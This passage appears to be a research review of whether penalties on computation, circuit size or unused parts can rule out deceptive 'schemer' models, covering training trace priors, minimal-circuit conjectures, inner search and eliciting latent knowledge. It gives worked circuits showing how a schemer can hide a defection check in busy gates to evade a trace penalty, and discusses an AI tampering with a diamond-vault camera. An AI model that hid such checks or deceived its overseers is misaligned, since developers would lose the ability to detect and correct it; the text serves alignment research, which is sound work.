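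Another commenter suggested relying on weight decay, a common technique that shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. Training pushes the weights that help with the task back up, while idle ones fade. If each step shrinks an idle weight by 0.01 per cent, 100,000 steps reduce it to less than a twenty-thousandth of its original size. The check gate's connection to the output would fade in this way, because it has no effect on the loss in training. Many developers already use weight decay, so ordinary training may already remove the simplest dormant checks.

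### Hiding the check in busy gates

A schemer can pass Jermyn's test if its check shares gates with useful work. The same bad behaviour can come from a circuit of five gates, none of which is idle:

- g<sub>1</sub> = v XOR a
- g<sub>2</sub> = u AND g<sub>1</sub>
- g<sub>3</sub> = (NOT u) AND a
- g<sub>4</sub> = g<sub>2</sub> OR g<sub>3</sub>
- output = g<sub>4</sub> XOR b

If u is 0, g<sub>4</sub> equals a. If u is 1 and v is 0, g<sub>1</sub> equals a, so g<sub>4</sub> does too. The output is therefore a XOR b on every training input. If u and v are both 1, g<sub>4</sub> is the opposite of a, so the output is wrong.

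| Circuit | Gate | Training inputs with output 1 (of 12) | Penalty at m = 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three gates | answer | 6 | 0.000002 |
| Three gates | check | 0 | 1 |
| Three gates | output | 6 | 0.000002 |
| Five gates | g<sub>1</sub> | 6 | 0.000002 |
| Five gates | g<sub>2</sub> | 2 | 0.026 |
| Five gates | g<sub>3</sub> | 4 | 0.0003 |
| Five gates | g<sub>4</sub> | 6 | 0.000002 |
| Five gates | output | 6 | 0.000002 |

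Two more gates reduced the trace penalty from 1 to less than 0.03. Jermyn expected something like this. He thought his priors gave only a few bits of protection, because hiding might take just a few extra gates.

A model might also hide its check for deployment without any pressure to do so. Suppose it learns to work as an interpreter, which follows a list of instructions using the same kind of machinery for each. This check would be one of those instructions. If a loop runs longer on some inputs than on others, the check falls in different layers, so no single gate is always 0. A commenter doubted that training would build scattered checks, since they take extra weights and bring no benefit. Jermyn replied that an interpreter is useful for other reasons.

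The prior also assumes that a check exists. Another commenter gave the example of a model that has seen only sums of one-digit numbers, then correctly adds 10 and 2. It may be using the same method as before, with no part becoming active for the first time. The simple deceptive program described earlier has no separate check either, so a penalty on idle parts would mainly catch the fast deceptive one.

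In *Training Trace Priors and Speed Priors*, Jermyn finds that the two kinds of prior share little beyond a preference for replacing a calculation that always gives the same result with its stored answer. Trace priors seem to favour models whose inner search looks for complicated algorithms. Jermyn thought this might help avoid deceptive models.

### Looking at several gates together

Jermyn also considered multigate priors, which penalise combinations of gate outputs that never occur in training. These are meant to catch a check built from gates that are in use during training. In the five-gate circuit, g<sub>4</sub> always equals the input a during training, so the pair takes only two of its four possible combinations of values. The other two occur only when the schemer defects.

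Harmless circuits also have combinations of values that never occur. An AND gate never outputs 1 when one of its inputs is 0, and if a circuit calculates something twice, the two results always match. A multigate prior penalises this kind of redundancy, which could make models harder to read and harder for training to modify.

A group of k gates has 2<sup>k</sup> possible combinations of outputs, so N training inputs are enough to study groups of at most about log<sub>2</sub> N gates, or 19 gates for a million inputs. The number of groups also grows quickly with their size. A circuit of 1,000 gates contains 499,500 pairs, about 166 million groups of three and roughly 7 × 10<sup>39</sup> groups of 19. A developer could therefore examine only very small groups, and could miss a check that uses a slightly larger one.

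Jermyn's last variant, the embedding prior, compresses the outputs of all the gates into a point in a space with few dimensions. The developer divides this space into small cubes and penalises a model whose training inputs reach only a few of them. With three dimensions and 10 divisions along each, there are 1,000 cubes, however many gates the circuit has. The developer could train the compression to keep similar gate outputs, or the states produced by similar inputs, close together. The compression can ignore redundant gates, but it may also ignore parts of the model that training never reaches, such as a dormant check. Jermyn compared the problem to fuzzing, a way of testing software by feeding it many unusual inputs to reach as much of the program as possible. He hoped that fuzzing research had methods for dealing with blind spots.

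### Shrinking a finished model

Pruning removes parts of a model after training, usually those that matter least to its performance. In the three-gate circuit, fixing the check gate at 0 changes none of the 12 training outputs, so pruning would turn the schemer into an honest circuit. The five-gate circuit is harder to prune because fixing any one of its gates at 0 or 1 changes at least two of the 12 outputs. A method that tests one gate at a time would therefore leave them all in place. A search over every possible circuit would still find that a single gate can produce all 12 outputs.

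Distillation trains a smaller model to copy a larger one's outputs. If the copying used only the 12 training inputs, the smallest circuit that matched the outputs would be a XOR b, which lacks the hidden behaviour. If the copying also used deployment inputs on which the schemer had defected, the copy would learn to defect too. A real language model gives probabilities for many possible words, so its outputs might contain traces of a hidden goal even on harmless inputs.

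Compression can also make a model's functions harder to separate. When Korznikov and colleagues distilled the neuron layers of their sparse model into ordinary dense ones, each dense neuron combined the roles of about 150 sparse neurons. If a hidden behaviour relied on one of those 150 roles, removing the dense neuron would also damage the others.

There is some evidence that pruning can remove harmful behaviour from a dense model. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim cite a 2026 study by Orgad and colleagues, which found that a language model's ability to produce harmful text depends on a compact set of weights that can be pruned. Researchers can find these weights by prompting the model for harmful text and seeing which ones it needs, but they can't do this for a behaviour they don't know how to trigger. Shrinking a model can also bring out unwanted behaviour, for example if pruning removes the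 weights that were suppressing it.

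## Can the smallest circuit for a task still be deceptive?

Pruning can leave a hidden check in place because it tests one part at a time. Christiano conjectures in *Open question* that if a developer could instead get the smallest circuit that does the task, that circuit would not be a schemer. If a schemer reasons its way to good behaviour in training, some smaller circuit can behave well without that reasoning.

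Christiano wanted a strong argument for safety, not just a method that seems to work in practice. He chose small circuits because people have unusually clear intuitions about them. The question is still partly open. Richard Ngo's history of the field, published in August 2026 and discussed in *did the alignment community underestimate its power*, links to Christiano's post but doesn't give Ngo's own answer. Ngo complains that most alignment researchers no longer aim at conceptual progress, which may be one reason so few have worked on the question since 2022.

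The conjecture matters only for some tasks. A circuit that gives the right output on every possible input can't misbehave, whatever it computes internally. Deception is possible only if the task tolerates some mistakes or leaves the output unspecified for some inputs, such as situations that never came up in training. Christiano's example is the smallest circuit that predicts his behaviour to a given level of accuracy.

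Some preferences need no extra gates. A commenter gave the example of a program that checks every route for a travelling salesman and returns the shortest. If two routes tie, the program returns the one it checked first. A schemer that wanted the salesman to start in a particular city could sometimes achieve this by changing the order in which the program checks the routes. If this counted as bias, almost any program that picks one of several equally good answers would be biased, so the commenter suggested that the conjecture should specify which preferences matter.

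### Why is the conjecture hard to prove?

Christiano thought the most serious difficulty was that nobody had defined a "daemon" precisely. Even with a definition, the natural proof, a recipe for turning any schemer into a smaller circuit for the same task, runs into trouble. This is easy for the 1,043-gate schemer described earlier, because the gates that determine whether it behaves form a separate block, and removing them leaves an honest circuit of 1,000 gates.

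A schemer's gates could be far more tangled. In cryptography, obfuscation means rewriting a program so that it gives the same outputs but reveals as little as possible about how it works. Suppose someone obfuscates the 1,043-gate schemer into a circuit of 50,000 gates, in which no separate block does the deciding. Christiano argues that if the obfuscation is good enough, no efficient procedure can turn this circuit into a smaller one that still does the task. That would rule out most of the obvious ways to prove the conjecture, which rely on such a procedure.

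The obfuscated schemer does not refute the conjecture, because obfuscation makes a circuit larger and the 1,000-gate circuit still exists. In principle, someone could find that circuit by trying every circuit of its size, but there are too many to try in practice. If each gate is one of two kinds and connects to any of about half a million pairs of signals, it has about a million possible settings, so a thousand gates allow up to about 10<sup>6,000</sup> circuits.

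A commenter asked whether this settled the matter, since every obfuscated circuit must have a tidy circuit behind it, which should be no larger. The reply was that this is a good reason to believe the conjecture but not a proof, because obfuscation is only one known way for a circuit to be tangled. A proof also has to cover tangled circuits that never had a tidy version. It could in principle show that a smaller circuit exists without saying how to build it, but Christiano's post contains no such proof.

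### What if the task is to predict an enemy?

In one of the first proposed counterexamples, the deception comes from the task itself. Suppose developers train a circuit to predict an opponent's moves in a series of games, so that they can play against it. The smallest accurate predictor may have to reproduce the opponent's reasoning, in which case it contains an agent that wants the developers to lose.

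This seems unfair, since the developers asked for a model of an enemy and got one. The commenter who proposed it therefore changed the example so that the later games differ from the training games and the opponent knows this. During training, the opponent imitates a different player, whose strategy leads the developers to respond in the most exploitable way. In poker, for example, it might fold to every large bet so that the developers learn to bluff constantly. The predictor reproduces the imitated player, and the developers win every training game but lose when the games change and the opponent starts calling their bluffs.

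The example works only if the opponent's behaviour in training is complicated. If the opponent simply folds to large bets, the smallest predictor can store that rule and leave out the search that led to it. For the smallest predictor to include the search, the opponent's moves must be so varied that running the search takes fewer gates than storing its results.

The opponent had planted the deception in the data, where any accurate predictor would pick it up, so penalising size also did not create it. Another commenter later asked whether the search for small circuits could itself cause deception. If it cannot, a size penalty might still help on tasks that contain no opponent.

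### A circuit that learns while it runs

Hubinger's *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* argues that the smallest circuit for a varied set of tasks might contain a learning procedure that works out a solution to each task as the circuit runs, rather than the solutions themselves. This procedure searches for solutions inside the circuit, and it might find a deceptive one. The argument does not depend on adversarial data.

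Suppose each task provides some labelled pictures and asks for the right label for a new one, with different categories in each task. A circuit could store a finished solution to every task at 1,000,000 gates each. Or it could contain a general learner of 1,000,000,000 gates, which reads the labelled pictures, finds a policy (a rule for choosing outputs) that fits them, and applies it to the new picture. The two sizes are equal when

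1,000,000 × number of tasks = 1,000,000,000,

which is at 1,000 tasks. With 100 tasks, storing the solutions takes only 100 million gates. With 5,000 tasks it takes 5 billion, and the learner is a fifth of the size. Hubinger accepts that the smallest circuit will probably look like a lookup table at first, but expects learning to become cheaper once there are enough tasks.

The argument rests on two assumptions:

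- There is a set of natural tasks for which the smallest circuit searches for a policy and then runs it.
- On at least one of these tasks, the search finds a deceptive policy.

Hubinger then combines the tasks into one. He treats each task as a set of states, the actions available in each state, a rule for what happens next and a reward. The combined task contains all the states of all the original tasks. Each episode starts in one of the original tasks, picked at random, and stays there until the end. If there are n tasks and each is equally likely, a policy π has an expected reward on the combined task of

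V(π) = (V<sub>1</sub>(π) + V<sub>2</sub>(π) + … + V<sub>n</sub>(π)) / n,

where V<sub>i</sub>(π) is its expected reward on task i. This is just the average over the original set. Any circuit that reaches a given average on the set therefore reaches the same score on the combined task, and the smallest circuit is the same in both cases. By the first assumption, that circuit searches for a policy. By the second, it finds a deceptive one in some of the states. The combined task is therefore a single task whose smallest circuit behaves deceptively.

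A circuit can be deceptive even if the circuit as a whole has no hidden goal. Its learning procedure searches for a policy that scores well, as the task requires, and the policy it finds is the deceptive part. A defence that checked only the learning procedure for deception would miss this.

Hubinger supports the first assumption by pointing out that people use machine learning for such tasks because it is the best method they have. He also quotes Ortega and colleagues, who argued that an agent with limited capacity can start learning in this way without anyone intending it. For the second assumption, he suggests that if real-world data mostly follow simple rules, a fast learner has to favour simple policies to some extent, and schemers may have an advantage among simple policies. He does not name a specific task on which this happens.

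### How much does the argument prove?

The construction shows only that asking whether deception can arise in a set of tasks is equivalent to asking whether it can arise in a single task. A commenter noticed that the proof uses no property of deception, so any other property could take its place. For example, if the smallest circuit for a set of tasks outputs an odd number somewhere in one of them, then by the same reasoning there is a single task whose smallest circuit outputs an odd number. The reverse holds trivially, because a single task is a set with one member. The proof does not use the fact that the circuit searches for policies either.

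Hubinger agreed that the proof was more general than he had presented it. He had described the inner search to make the assumptions plausible, so the argument depends on whether those assumptions are true.

The main objection is to the first assumption. Another commenter pointed out that Christiano's shortcut applies to a search as well as to a schemer's reasoning. If a search always finds the same policy for a given task, a circuit could contain that policy and leave out the search. People use machine learning to recognise images because nobody knows how to write the rules down, but the smallest circuit does not depend on what anyone knows how to write.

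Hubinger replied with the example of finding the lowest point of any bowl-shaped function. There are infinitely many such functions, so no table can hold all the answers, and he would be surprised if a direct method beat something like gradient descent. The commenter agreed that a table would not work, but still expected the smallest circuit to combine very good rules of thumb. In the example above, if 900 million gates of shared rules could solve all 5,000 tasks, the billion-gate learner would no longer be the smallest circuit.

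A circuit can't store the answers to some tasks because the necessary information appears only in the input. If each task uses newly invented categories, the circuit has to use the labelled pictures. It could do so by comparing the new picture with each labelled one and copying the label of the closest match. This is a kind of learning, but it involves no search among policies that might include a schemer. The first assumption needs tasks that are too varied for stored rules and too hard for a fixed method like this.

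The argument is also weaker for running time than for circuit size. Every gate in a circuit operates on every input, so a circuit with 5,000 stored solutions always uses all 5 billion gates. A computer that can jump straight to the right solution runs only that solution. At one step per gate, this takes about 1,000,000 steps however many tasks there are, compared with 1,000,000,000 for the learner. A commenter agreed that a table of stored solutions always beats learning if a program can pick which part of its memory to use. A penalty on time alone would therefore not favour the learner, although a penalty on time and length together might.

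Chess endings suggest what a combined penalty would produce. Complete tables of the right move in every ending with a few pieces can take up petabytes, while the program that computes them takes up kilobytes. A commenter expected the best compromise to be storing the most common endings in a few megabytes and calculating the rest when needed. That program would do some of the search that Hubinger's argument requires, but only in rare positions, where a developer would be least likely to notice a problem.

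A critic of the argument said in 2022 that ordinary training does not look for small or fast circuits. The network's size and running time are fixed before training starts, and gradient descent favours solutions with small weights. The critic also doubted that search is the most efficient way to do modern tasks on modern networks. If it isn't, gradient descent would not select for it. This objection concerns what usually happens, whereas Hubinger asks whether a penalty could rule out deception in every case, and one bad task is enough to show that it couldn't. The critic also thought that Hubinger's construction could probably be adapted to weight size, so the remaining disagreement is about whether search is ever the most efficient method.

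### Could anyone find the smallest circuit?

The conjecture is about the smallest circuit, which developers have no practical way to find. The minimum circuit size problem is to work out how many gates that circuit has, given a table of the function's output for every possible input. Carmosino, Dang and Jackman, in *Simple Circuit Extensions for XOR in PTIME* (2026), explain that under standard conjectures in cryptography, no algorithm can solve this problem in polynomial time. After nearly fifty years of trying, researchers have neither proved nor disproved that it is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose answers are quick to check.

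Researchers have proved that finding the smallest circuit is computationally hard for several variants of the problem. In one, the circuit has more than one output. In another, the table of correct outputs has gaps and any circuit that matches the remaining entries will do, although the proof for this version uses a randomised method. The version with gaps is closer to what a developer faces, because training data give the right answer for only some inputs. These results are about the hardest cases, so the smallest circuit for a particular task might be easier to find. However, a table of every input to a language model would be far too large to write down.

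Proving that a circuit is the smallest is also extremely hard. Shannon showed in 1949 that almost all functions need nearly as many gates as a lookup table. But according to Carmosino and colleagues, the best lower bound proved for any specific function in NP, the class of problems whose answers are quick to check, is only about five gates per input bit. For such a function with 1,000 input bits, that is about 5,000 gates, so a developer with an honest circuit of a million gates could not rule out a smaller scheming one.

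Parity is a rare exception. Researchers know that every smallest circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates for parity is a tree of blocks, each of which finds the parity of two signals. For 16 bits, the tree has 15 blocks of three gates each, or 45 gates if NOT gates are not counted, and it can take almost 9.7 million shapes. Carmosino and colleagues say that for other functions, including some only slightly more complicated, describing the smallest circuits seems to take exhaustive case-by-case analysis.

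This limits how developers could use the conjecture, though it isn't evidence against it. Training would at best find a circuit close to the smallest size. In the earlier example the schemer had 1,043 gates and the honest circuit 1,000, so a method that came within 5 per cent of the minimum could still return the schemer. If scheming adds only 0.1 per cent, as Carlsmith roughly estimates, the method would have to come within 0.1 per cent of the minimum to exclude it. A safety guarantee would have to cover every circuit within the method's margin of error, not only the smallest.

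### Why a time penalty may stop at the first level

An inner search also can't find the smallest policy, and it has much less computation than the training run that produced it. Hubinger calls the problem of making the same penalty govern the algorithms that an inner search finds "forwarding the guarantee". He compares it to asking which training processes would produce models that use the same training process themselves.

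Speed does not forward automatically, because the fastest way to search for a policy rarely finds the fastest policy. Suppose an inner search considers n candidates. It takes m steps to come up with each one, f steps to run it and l steps to score the result. It then runs the winner, which takes f* steps. The total is

n × (m + f + l) + f*.

With 1,000 candidates, m = 10, f = 100, l = 10 and f* = 100, this comes to 1,000 × 120 + 100 = 120,100 steps. The selected policy accounts for less than 0.1 per cent of them. If the search selected a schemer that takes 104 steps instead, the total would rise by four steps, or about 0.003 per cent, whereas considering one more candidate would add 120. A penalty on total time therefore strongly favours a shorter search and only barely favours a faster policy.

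Gradient descent adjusts the whole model, including any learning procedure inside it, so one hope was that the penalty would still reach the inner search. In this example, however, the pressure on the winning policy's speed would amount to four steps in 120,100.

In 2022 James Lucassen, mentored by Hubinger, spent a summer looking for a penalty that is a fixed point, meaning that the best-scoring search under it uses the same penalty internally. He reported that roughly none of his attempts worked. A pure time penalty is not a fixed point, since fast searches often favour simple programs. A pure length penalty may not be one either, since a very short search program would tend to run many candidates in parallel and stop at the first to succeed, which favours fast ones. Lucassen hoped that some mixture of the two would be a fixed point.

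### Searching by dovetailing

His first model of an inner search was dovetailing, a simple way to test every possible program without getting stuck on one that never stops. In each round, the search adds the next shortest program to its list and runs every program on the list for one more step. It stops when some program finishes with the right answer.

There are about 2<sup>length</sup> programs up to a given length, so a program joins the list at roughly round 2<sup>length</sup> and finishes after as many further rounds as it has steps. The search picks the successful program with the lowest

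steps + 2<sup>length</sup>.

Suppose two programs solve the task. One is 10 bits long and takes 5,000 steps, so it finishes at round 5,000 + 1,024 = 6,024. The other is 14 bits long and takes 100 steps, so it finishes at round 100 + 16,384 = 16,484. The search picks the 10-bit program, even though it is 50 times slower.

A search can favour speed more by adding several programs at a time. If it adds k programs per round, the 14-bit program joins k times sooner. By round R, the search has run about kR<sup>2</sup>/2 steps in total, if none of the other programs stops early.

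| Programs added per round | 10-bit program finishes | 14-bit program finishes | Program picked | Total steps run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Round 6,024 | Round 16,484 | 10-bit | 18 million |
| 4 | Round 5,256 | Round 4,196 | 14-bit | 35 million |
| 164 | Round 5,006 | Round 200 | 14-bit | 3.3 million |

A time penalty on the whole search would favour adding 164 programs per round, which finds the faster program, but the search still depends on length as well as speed. For a program of length l that takes t steps, the total time is lowest when k = 2<sup>l</sup>/t, where it comes to 2 × 2<sup>l</sup> × t. Even with the best choice of k, finding a program takes less total time when l + log<sub>2</sub> t is smaller, the same trade-off as in Schmidhuber's FAST procedure. A developer who penalised only time would therefore get an inner search that still gave length a lot of weight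 and could select a shorter schemer over a faster aligned policy.

Real searches would also have to use one value of k for many tasks, and Lucassen could not work out which value would win overall. Ratios that behave almost identically can take different numbers of bits to store, from none for 1 program to 1 step to about 12 for 63 programs to 64 steps. A small change in the penalty can also switch the result. In the example above, adding three programs per round picks the slow program and adding four picks the fast one. But the standard ways to prove that a fixed point exists need small changes in the penalty to have small effects. Lucassen also doubted that a strong speed penalty would lead to dovetailing at all, since a search that already knew something about the task would be much faster.

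### Other attempts at forwarding

Hubinger's construction works because a circuit can share one learning procedure between many tasks. Lucassen therefore considered tree-shaped circuits, where each gate sends its output to only one place, although inputs can go to any number of gates. Separate tasks can't share gates in these circuits. If the part that solves one task were larger than necessary, replacing it with a smaller one would shrink the whole tree. The smallest tree for many tasks therefore contains the smallest tree for each of them, so the penalty forwards. Lucassen sketched this argument and said he did not know how to prove it formally.

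However, a tree has to recalculate anything it uses more than once. An XOR gate made from AND, OR and NOT gates uses each of its two signals twice, so in a tree, each stage of a parity calculation needs two copies of everything before it. For 16 bits, the tree takes 255 gates, compared with 45 for a circuit that can reuse signals. For 1,024 bits, it takes more than a million, compared with 3,069. In a calculation of 100 steps that each use the previous result twice, the tree would need 2<sup>99</sup> copies of the first step. Lucassen thought this would probably prevent the circuit from generalising, because every extra possibility it had to consider would make the tree larger, and the smallest tree might end up close to a lookup table.

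Another idea was to make the rest of the search cheap, so that the winner's running time would be most of the total. Developers would give the model a tool that takes a program, runs it on a set of training examples that they have chosen, and returns only the average score. The model would have to account for just a small fraction of the time the tool uses. The tool handles the f and l steps in the formula. With a discount of 99.9 per cent, the total in the earlier example falls to

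1,000 × (10 + 0.11) + 100 = 10,210 steps.

Coming up with the candidates now takes almost all the time, and the winner still takes only about 1 per cent. No discount on the tool can bring the total below 10,100. The penalty would then favour programs that are quick to come up with, which Lucassen thought seemed a lot like favouring simple ones. The model could also get the discount by passing the tool other calculations disguised as programs. The developers would have to apply the discount afresh at each level, or a search inside the tool could run with almost no penalty. On a natural task, they would not know which smaller tasks the model was searching for solutions to, so they couldn't choose the right examples.

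Lucassen also tried to make the inner search visible. The model would have two outputs. One indicates whether the model is answering the question itself or writing a program to answer it, and the other contains the answer or the program. Any program the model writes has the same two outputs, so it can answer or write another program, and so on until one answers. The developers then penalise only the time taken by the program that answers.

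This depends on what information the model has when it writes a program. If it is given the question, it can spend a million steps working out that the answer is 42, then write a program that prints 42. The program takes one step, and the penalty doesn't count the million steps before it. Without any information about the question, the model can't tailor a program to it, so there is no point in writing one. Lucassen could not find an intermediate option that worked. A small penalty on the earlier levels would stop them from running forever, but it would also encourage them to consider fewer programs, which might leave out the fast ones.

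A commenter on Christiano's question suggested in 2021 that people could do the forwarding. Suppose developers had a search method that penalises computation, performs well and never produces schemers. They use it to train a model, which then has to make a forecast that nobody can check for years. The model runs an ordinary search of its own, finds a predictor that did well on past data and reports that predictor's forecast. A person judging the forecast would know that the safer method was available, and would trust its predictions more whenever the two disagreed. Training on that person's judgements would push the model to use the safer method too.

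This only works if the person can tell which kind of search the model ran, and if the safer kind is as good. The commenter found Hubinger's argument a reasonably convincing answer to Christiano and was unsure whether a speed penalty could work at every level in this way. But the commenter thought the idea plausible enough that one counterexample should not discourage researchers from pursuing speed penalties.

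## Would a computation penalty make a model report what it knows?

Developers could ask a model what it is hiding, but they would need a reason to trust the answer. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, considers how to train a model to answer honestly when people can't check what it says. A penalty on computation is one of the more hopeful ideas it examines.

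### The diamond and the camera

In their example, an AI system controls the machinery of a building that protects a diamond. Its predictor takes the camera footage so far and a proposed plan of action, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system then looks for plans whose predicted footage people approve of. Some of these plans are too complicated for anyone to follow. Such a plan might swap the diamond for a fake or feed the camera a false picture, and the footage would still look fine.

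To predict footage from a camera that someone has tampered with, the predictor has to account for the tampering somewhere in its calculations, and in this sense it "knows" about the tampering. Developers could therefore train a second network, the reporter, to read those calculations and answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They would train it on simple situations in which people are sure of the answer, and hope that it also answers honestly in the others.

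Two very different reporters would do equally well in this training:

- A translator finds the part of the predictor's calculations that represents the diamond and puts it into human terms.
- An imitator reads only the predicted footage and works out what a person who watched it would believe.

If a thief takes the diamond and leaves a convincing fake picture, the translator answers that the diamond is gone and the imitator answers that it is safe. Both fit the training data equally well, because the data contain only cases where people believe the truth. If people make mistakes in the training answers, the imitator copies the mistakes and gets a lower loss than the translator.

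*Eliciting latent knowledge* mostly sets such mistakes aside. But even feedback without mistakes can't reflect what developers never observe. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), a formal treatment of the problem, gives the example of a model that answers questions about the weather. If developers see measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind but not sunshine, their feedback can't depend directly on whether the sun was shining.

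### Why speed seemed to favour the translator

Christiano and colleagues first considered penalising the reporter's complexity. An imitator needs a complete model of how people reason, while a translator needs only a dictionary between the predictor's concepts and human ones. But the dictionary gets longer as the predictor becomes more detailed. If the predictor works with atoms instead of solid objects, "a person is in the room" becomes a complicated statement about atoms. The imitator stays the same size, so it is shorter than the translator when the predictor is detailed enough.

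They then considered penalising running time. The imitator has to work through a model of human reasoning to answer a question, while the translator can look up a result that the predictor has already calculated. Suppose that imitating a person takes 50,000 steps and that translating takes two steps for each of the predictor's variables that is relevant to the question. With 1,000 relevant variables, the translator needs only 2,000 steps. But Christiano and colleagues imagine a predictor with 10<sup>13</sup> variables. If one in a million of these were relevant, the translator would need 20 million steps.

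They show the same effect in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. The people in this example see only the number of live cells in each large block, and think in terms of moving objects. The translator has to compare the grid with an object's pattern cell by cell, so doubling the number of cells in the pattern doubles its work. The imitator uses only the coarse counts, and its work grows more slowly, so it is faster for large enough objects.

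The penalty may still favour the translator, because 50,000 steps may not be enough for the imitator. Working out what probably happened from limited evidence can be extremely hard, and a reporter that can't do it perfectly has to trade accuracy against time. The translator starts with the results of the predictor's own reasoning, which the imitator lacks. This advantage might increase as the predictor grows.

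Whether it helps depends on the training questions. Suppose that each step adds a billionth to the loss:

| Reporter | Steps | Loss on hard questions | Total | Loss on easy questions | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quick imitator | 50,000 | 0.10 | 0.10005 | 0.02 | 0.02005 |
| Thorough imitator | 50 million | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Translator | 20 million | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

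The translator has the lowest total with hard questions, and the quick imitator has the lowest with easy ones. Developers can't just add the hardest possible questions, because people have to know the answers, and both reporters might fail on a question about an encrypted message. The translator also needs a lower total than any other improved version of the imitator. An imitator with better rules of thumb that reached a loss of 0.03 in 5 million steps would have a total of 0.035, which would be the lowest even with the hard questions.

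The imitator may also need less extra computation, because a predictor that has to forecast what people do already contains a model of people, which the imitator could reuse. Christiano and colleagues set this possibility aside because they think an imitator that models people on its own is the harder problem.

They concluded that they couldn't rule out a set of training questions that would make the translator win, and that this counterexample "offers much more hope" than their previous ones. Hubinger was more sceptical in *Musings on the Speed Prior*. He argued that a time penalty can't work without a penalty on description length, and that the translator may still lose because its description may be far longer than the imitator's. He had found many extra terms that helped the translator more than the imitator, but none that worked without a preference for short descriptions. If the translator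 can be arbitrarily more complex than the imitator, none of these terms is a complete solution.

### Charging for the predictor's work as well

A further idea was to penalise the reporter for the part of the predictor's computation it relies on, as well as for its own. Suppose the predictor works through events in 100 stages. At stage 40, a thief puts a fake picture in front of the camera and takes the diamond, and at stage 90 the picture rips. The translator can answer after stage 40, but the imitator needs all 100 stages to determine whether anything on camera will make a person suspicious.

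But sometimes the predictor can compute what people will believe before it can compute what is true. Suppose a competent thief tampers with the camera at stage 20, and will steal the diamond at stage 40 only if nobody can detect it. By stage 20 it is clear that nobody will ever believe the diamond is missing. A reporter could stop as soon as it found that either the diamond will be safe or people will believe it is. It would answer "safe" after 20 stages, while an honest reporter would need 40. If this shortcut ever saves time in training, the penalty favours it.

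Christiano and colleagues also looked for inconsistencies between a reporter's answers to different questions. Suppose the system stops 1 per cent of robberies and tampers with the camera in another 1 per cent. The diamond then appears safe in about 2 per cent of cases. Suppose also that one harmless-looking action, such as repeatedly reading the same memory location, leads to tampering 49 per cent of the time. After this action, the diamond appears safe in about half of cases.

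The translator reports tampering in 49 per cent of those cases and a successful defence in 1 per cent, with no connection between the two. The imitator reasons like a person who doesn't know what the action does. Whenever the diamond appears safe, it treats tampering and a successful defence as equally good explanations, so it reports each in about 25 per cent of cases and hardly ever both. If the two reports were unrelated, it would give both in about 6 per cent of cases. Developers could penalise a reporter for giving both much less often than their separate frequencies predict.

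An imitator could adjust its answers to hide the pattern, but it would need to know where human beliefs are wrong. It might find enough of the errors by running a model only twice the size of the human one, instead of running the full predictor many times, which would be slow. If the predictor is 10<sup>12</sup> times the size of the human model, the imitator would then still be much faster than the translator. Christiano and colleagues call this argument "very far from watertight" and think some consistency check might still give the translator a large advantage.

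### The consistent circuit prior

A March 2022 forum post named the combination of circuit size and consistency the "consistent circuit prior". This prior rules out any reporter that gets a training answer wrong or fails a consistency check. Among the rest, each extra gate halves a reporter's probability. The prior's proposers considered circuit size the most promising approach available but did not expect the consistency check to add much. An imitator could answer as a person would on questions people can check, and make up a consistent story for the others. Making up the story takes extra gates, so the check does at least lower the imitator's probability.

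They therefore added a third ingredient, which they called the circuit distillation prior. It develops an idea from *Eliciting latent knowledge*. A translator depends on details of one particular predictor, such as whether its 38th and 187th variables are equal, and would give nonsense if attached to another. An imitator works with almost any predictor that contains a model of people. Knowing that a translator works therefore reveals much more about the predictor. The new prior gives the reporter credit for this:

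score = c(f) + c(M) − c(M<sub>min</sub>)

Here c counts gates, f is the reporter, M is the predictor, and M<sub>min</sub> is the smallest predictor with which f would still answer the training questions correctly. The reporter with the lowest score is selected. M<sub>min</sub> is the whole predictor for the translator, but only the part that models people for the imitator.

Suppose the predictor has 1,000,000 gates, 50,000 of which model people. The translator has 1,200,000 gates and the imitator has 400,000. On size alone, the imitator wins easily. With the credit, the translator scores 1,200,000 + 1,000,000 − 1,000,000 = 1,200,000, and the imitator scores 400,000 + 1,000,000 − 50,000 = 1,350,000. The translator now wins, and would win at any size below 1,350,000 gates.

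The proposers tested this against several ways for an imitator to cheat:

- It could give nonsense unless the predictor has at least 1,000,000 gates. This takes almost no gates and would earn full credit under the formula above, and it also defeats the version in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. But the formula is only an approximation. The exact rule asks how many bits it would take to identify the predictor, given that the reporter works with it. There are about 2<sup>1,000,000</sup> predictors of that size, so checking the size barely narrows them down.
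- It could store a copy of 100,000 of the predictor's gates and give nonsense if they don't match. This adds 100,000 gates to the imitator and 100,000 to M<sub>min</sub>, so it gains nothing.
- It could use a clever test that recognises the whole predictor from a small part. If the test took 100,000 gates, the translator could be at most 100,000 gates larger than the imitator and still win, instead of 950,000.
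- It could store a table of answers. But a reporter that stores something it could have read from the predictor depends on the predictor less, and so gets less credit.

The proposers thought a clever test would be hard to build, because it would need fewer gates than the predictor but a longer description. They couldn't rule one out. They also conceded that the credit is too small if the translator is much larger than the predictor, which they thought less likely when size is measured in gates than in description length. They did not work out how to apply the prior in real training.

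### What the prize entries added

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for solutions. *ELK prize results* reports that the center received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions, worth $274,000 in total. A proposal won a prize if it overcame all the counterexamples published by then, so a prize did not mean that the proposal worked. The judges also found new counterexamples to the winning ideas.

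Several winners penalised a reporter for reading too many of the predictor's activations. The judges replied that a few activations may be enough to show what people will believe but not what is true. Making the reporter always read the same few doesn't help, because a predictor might store a given fact in a different place each time. Adam Jermyn, who later proposed training trace priors, won a prize with Nicholas Schiefer for compressing the predictor's state before the reporter sees it. They aimed to keep enough information for honest answers and discard what would show exactly what a person would see. However, the most efficient compression might store only what a person would believe. The judges weren't sure that a reporter could calculate this quickly enough, and accepted that the proposal made the imitator's job harder.

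Another winning idea was to train a series of predictors, each slightly larger than the last, and penalise only the change from one reporter to the next. A translator for a simple predictor might be small, and updating it might always be a smaller change than switching to imitation. This fails if a predictor starts to represent the world in an entirely new way. The translator must then learn to translate the whole new representation, even if that representation has little influence at first, and adding an imitator for that part could be a smaller change.

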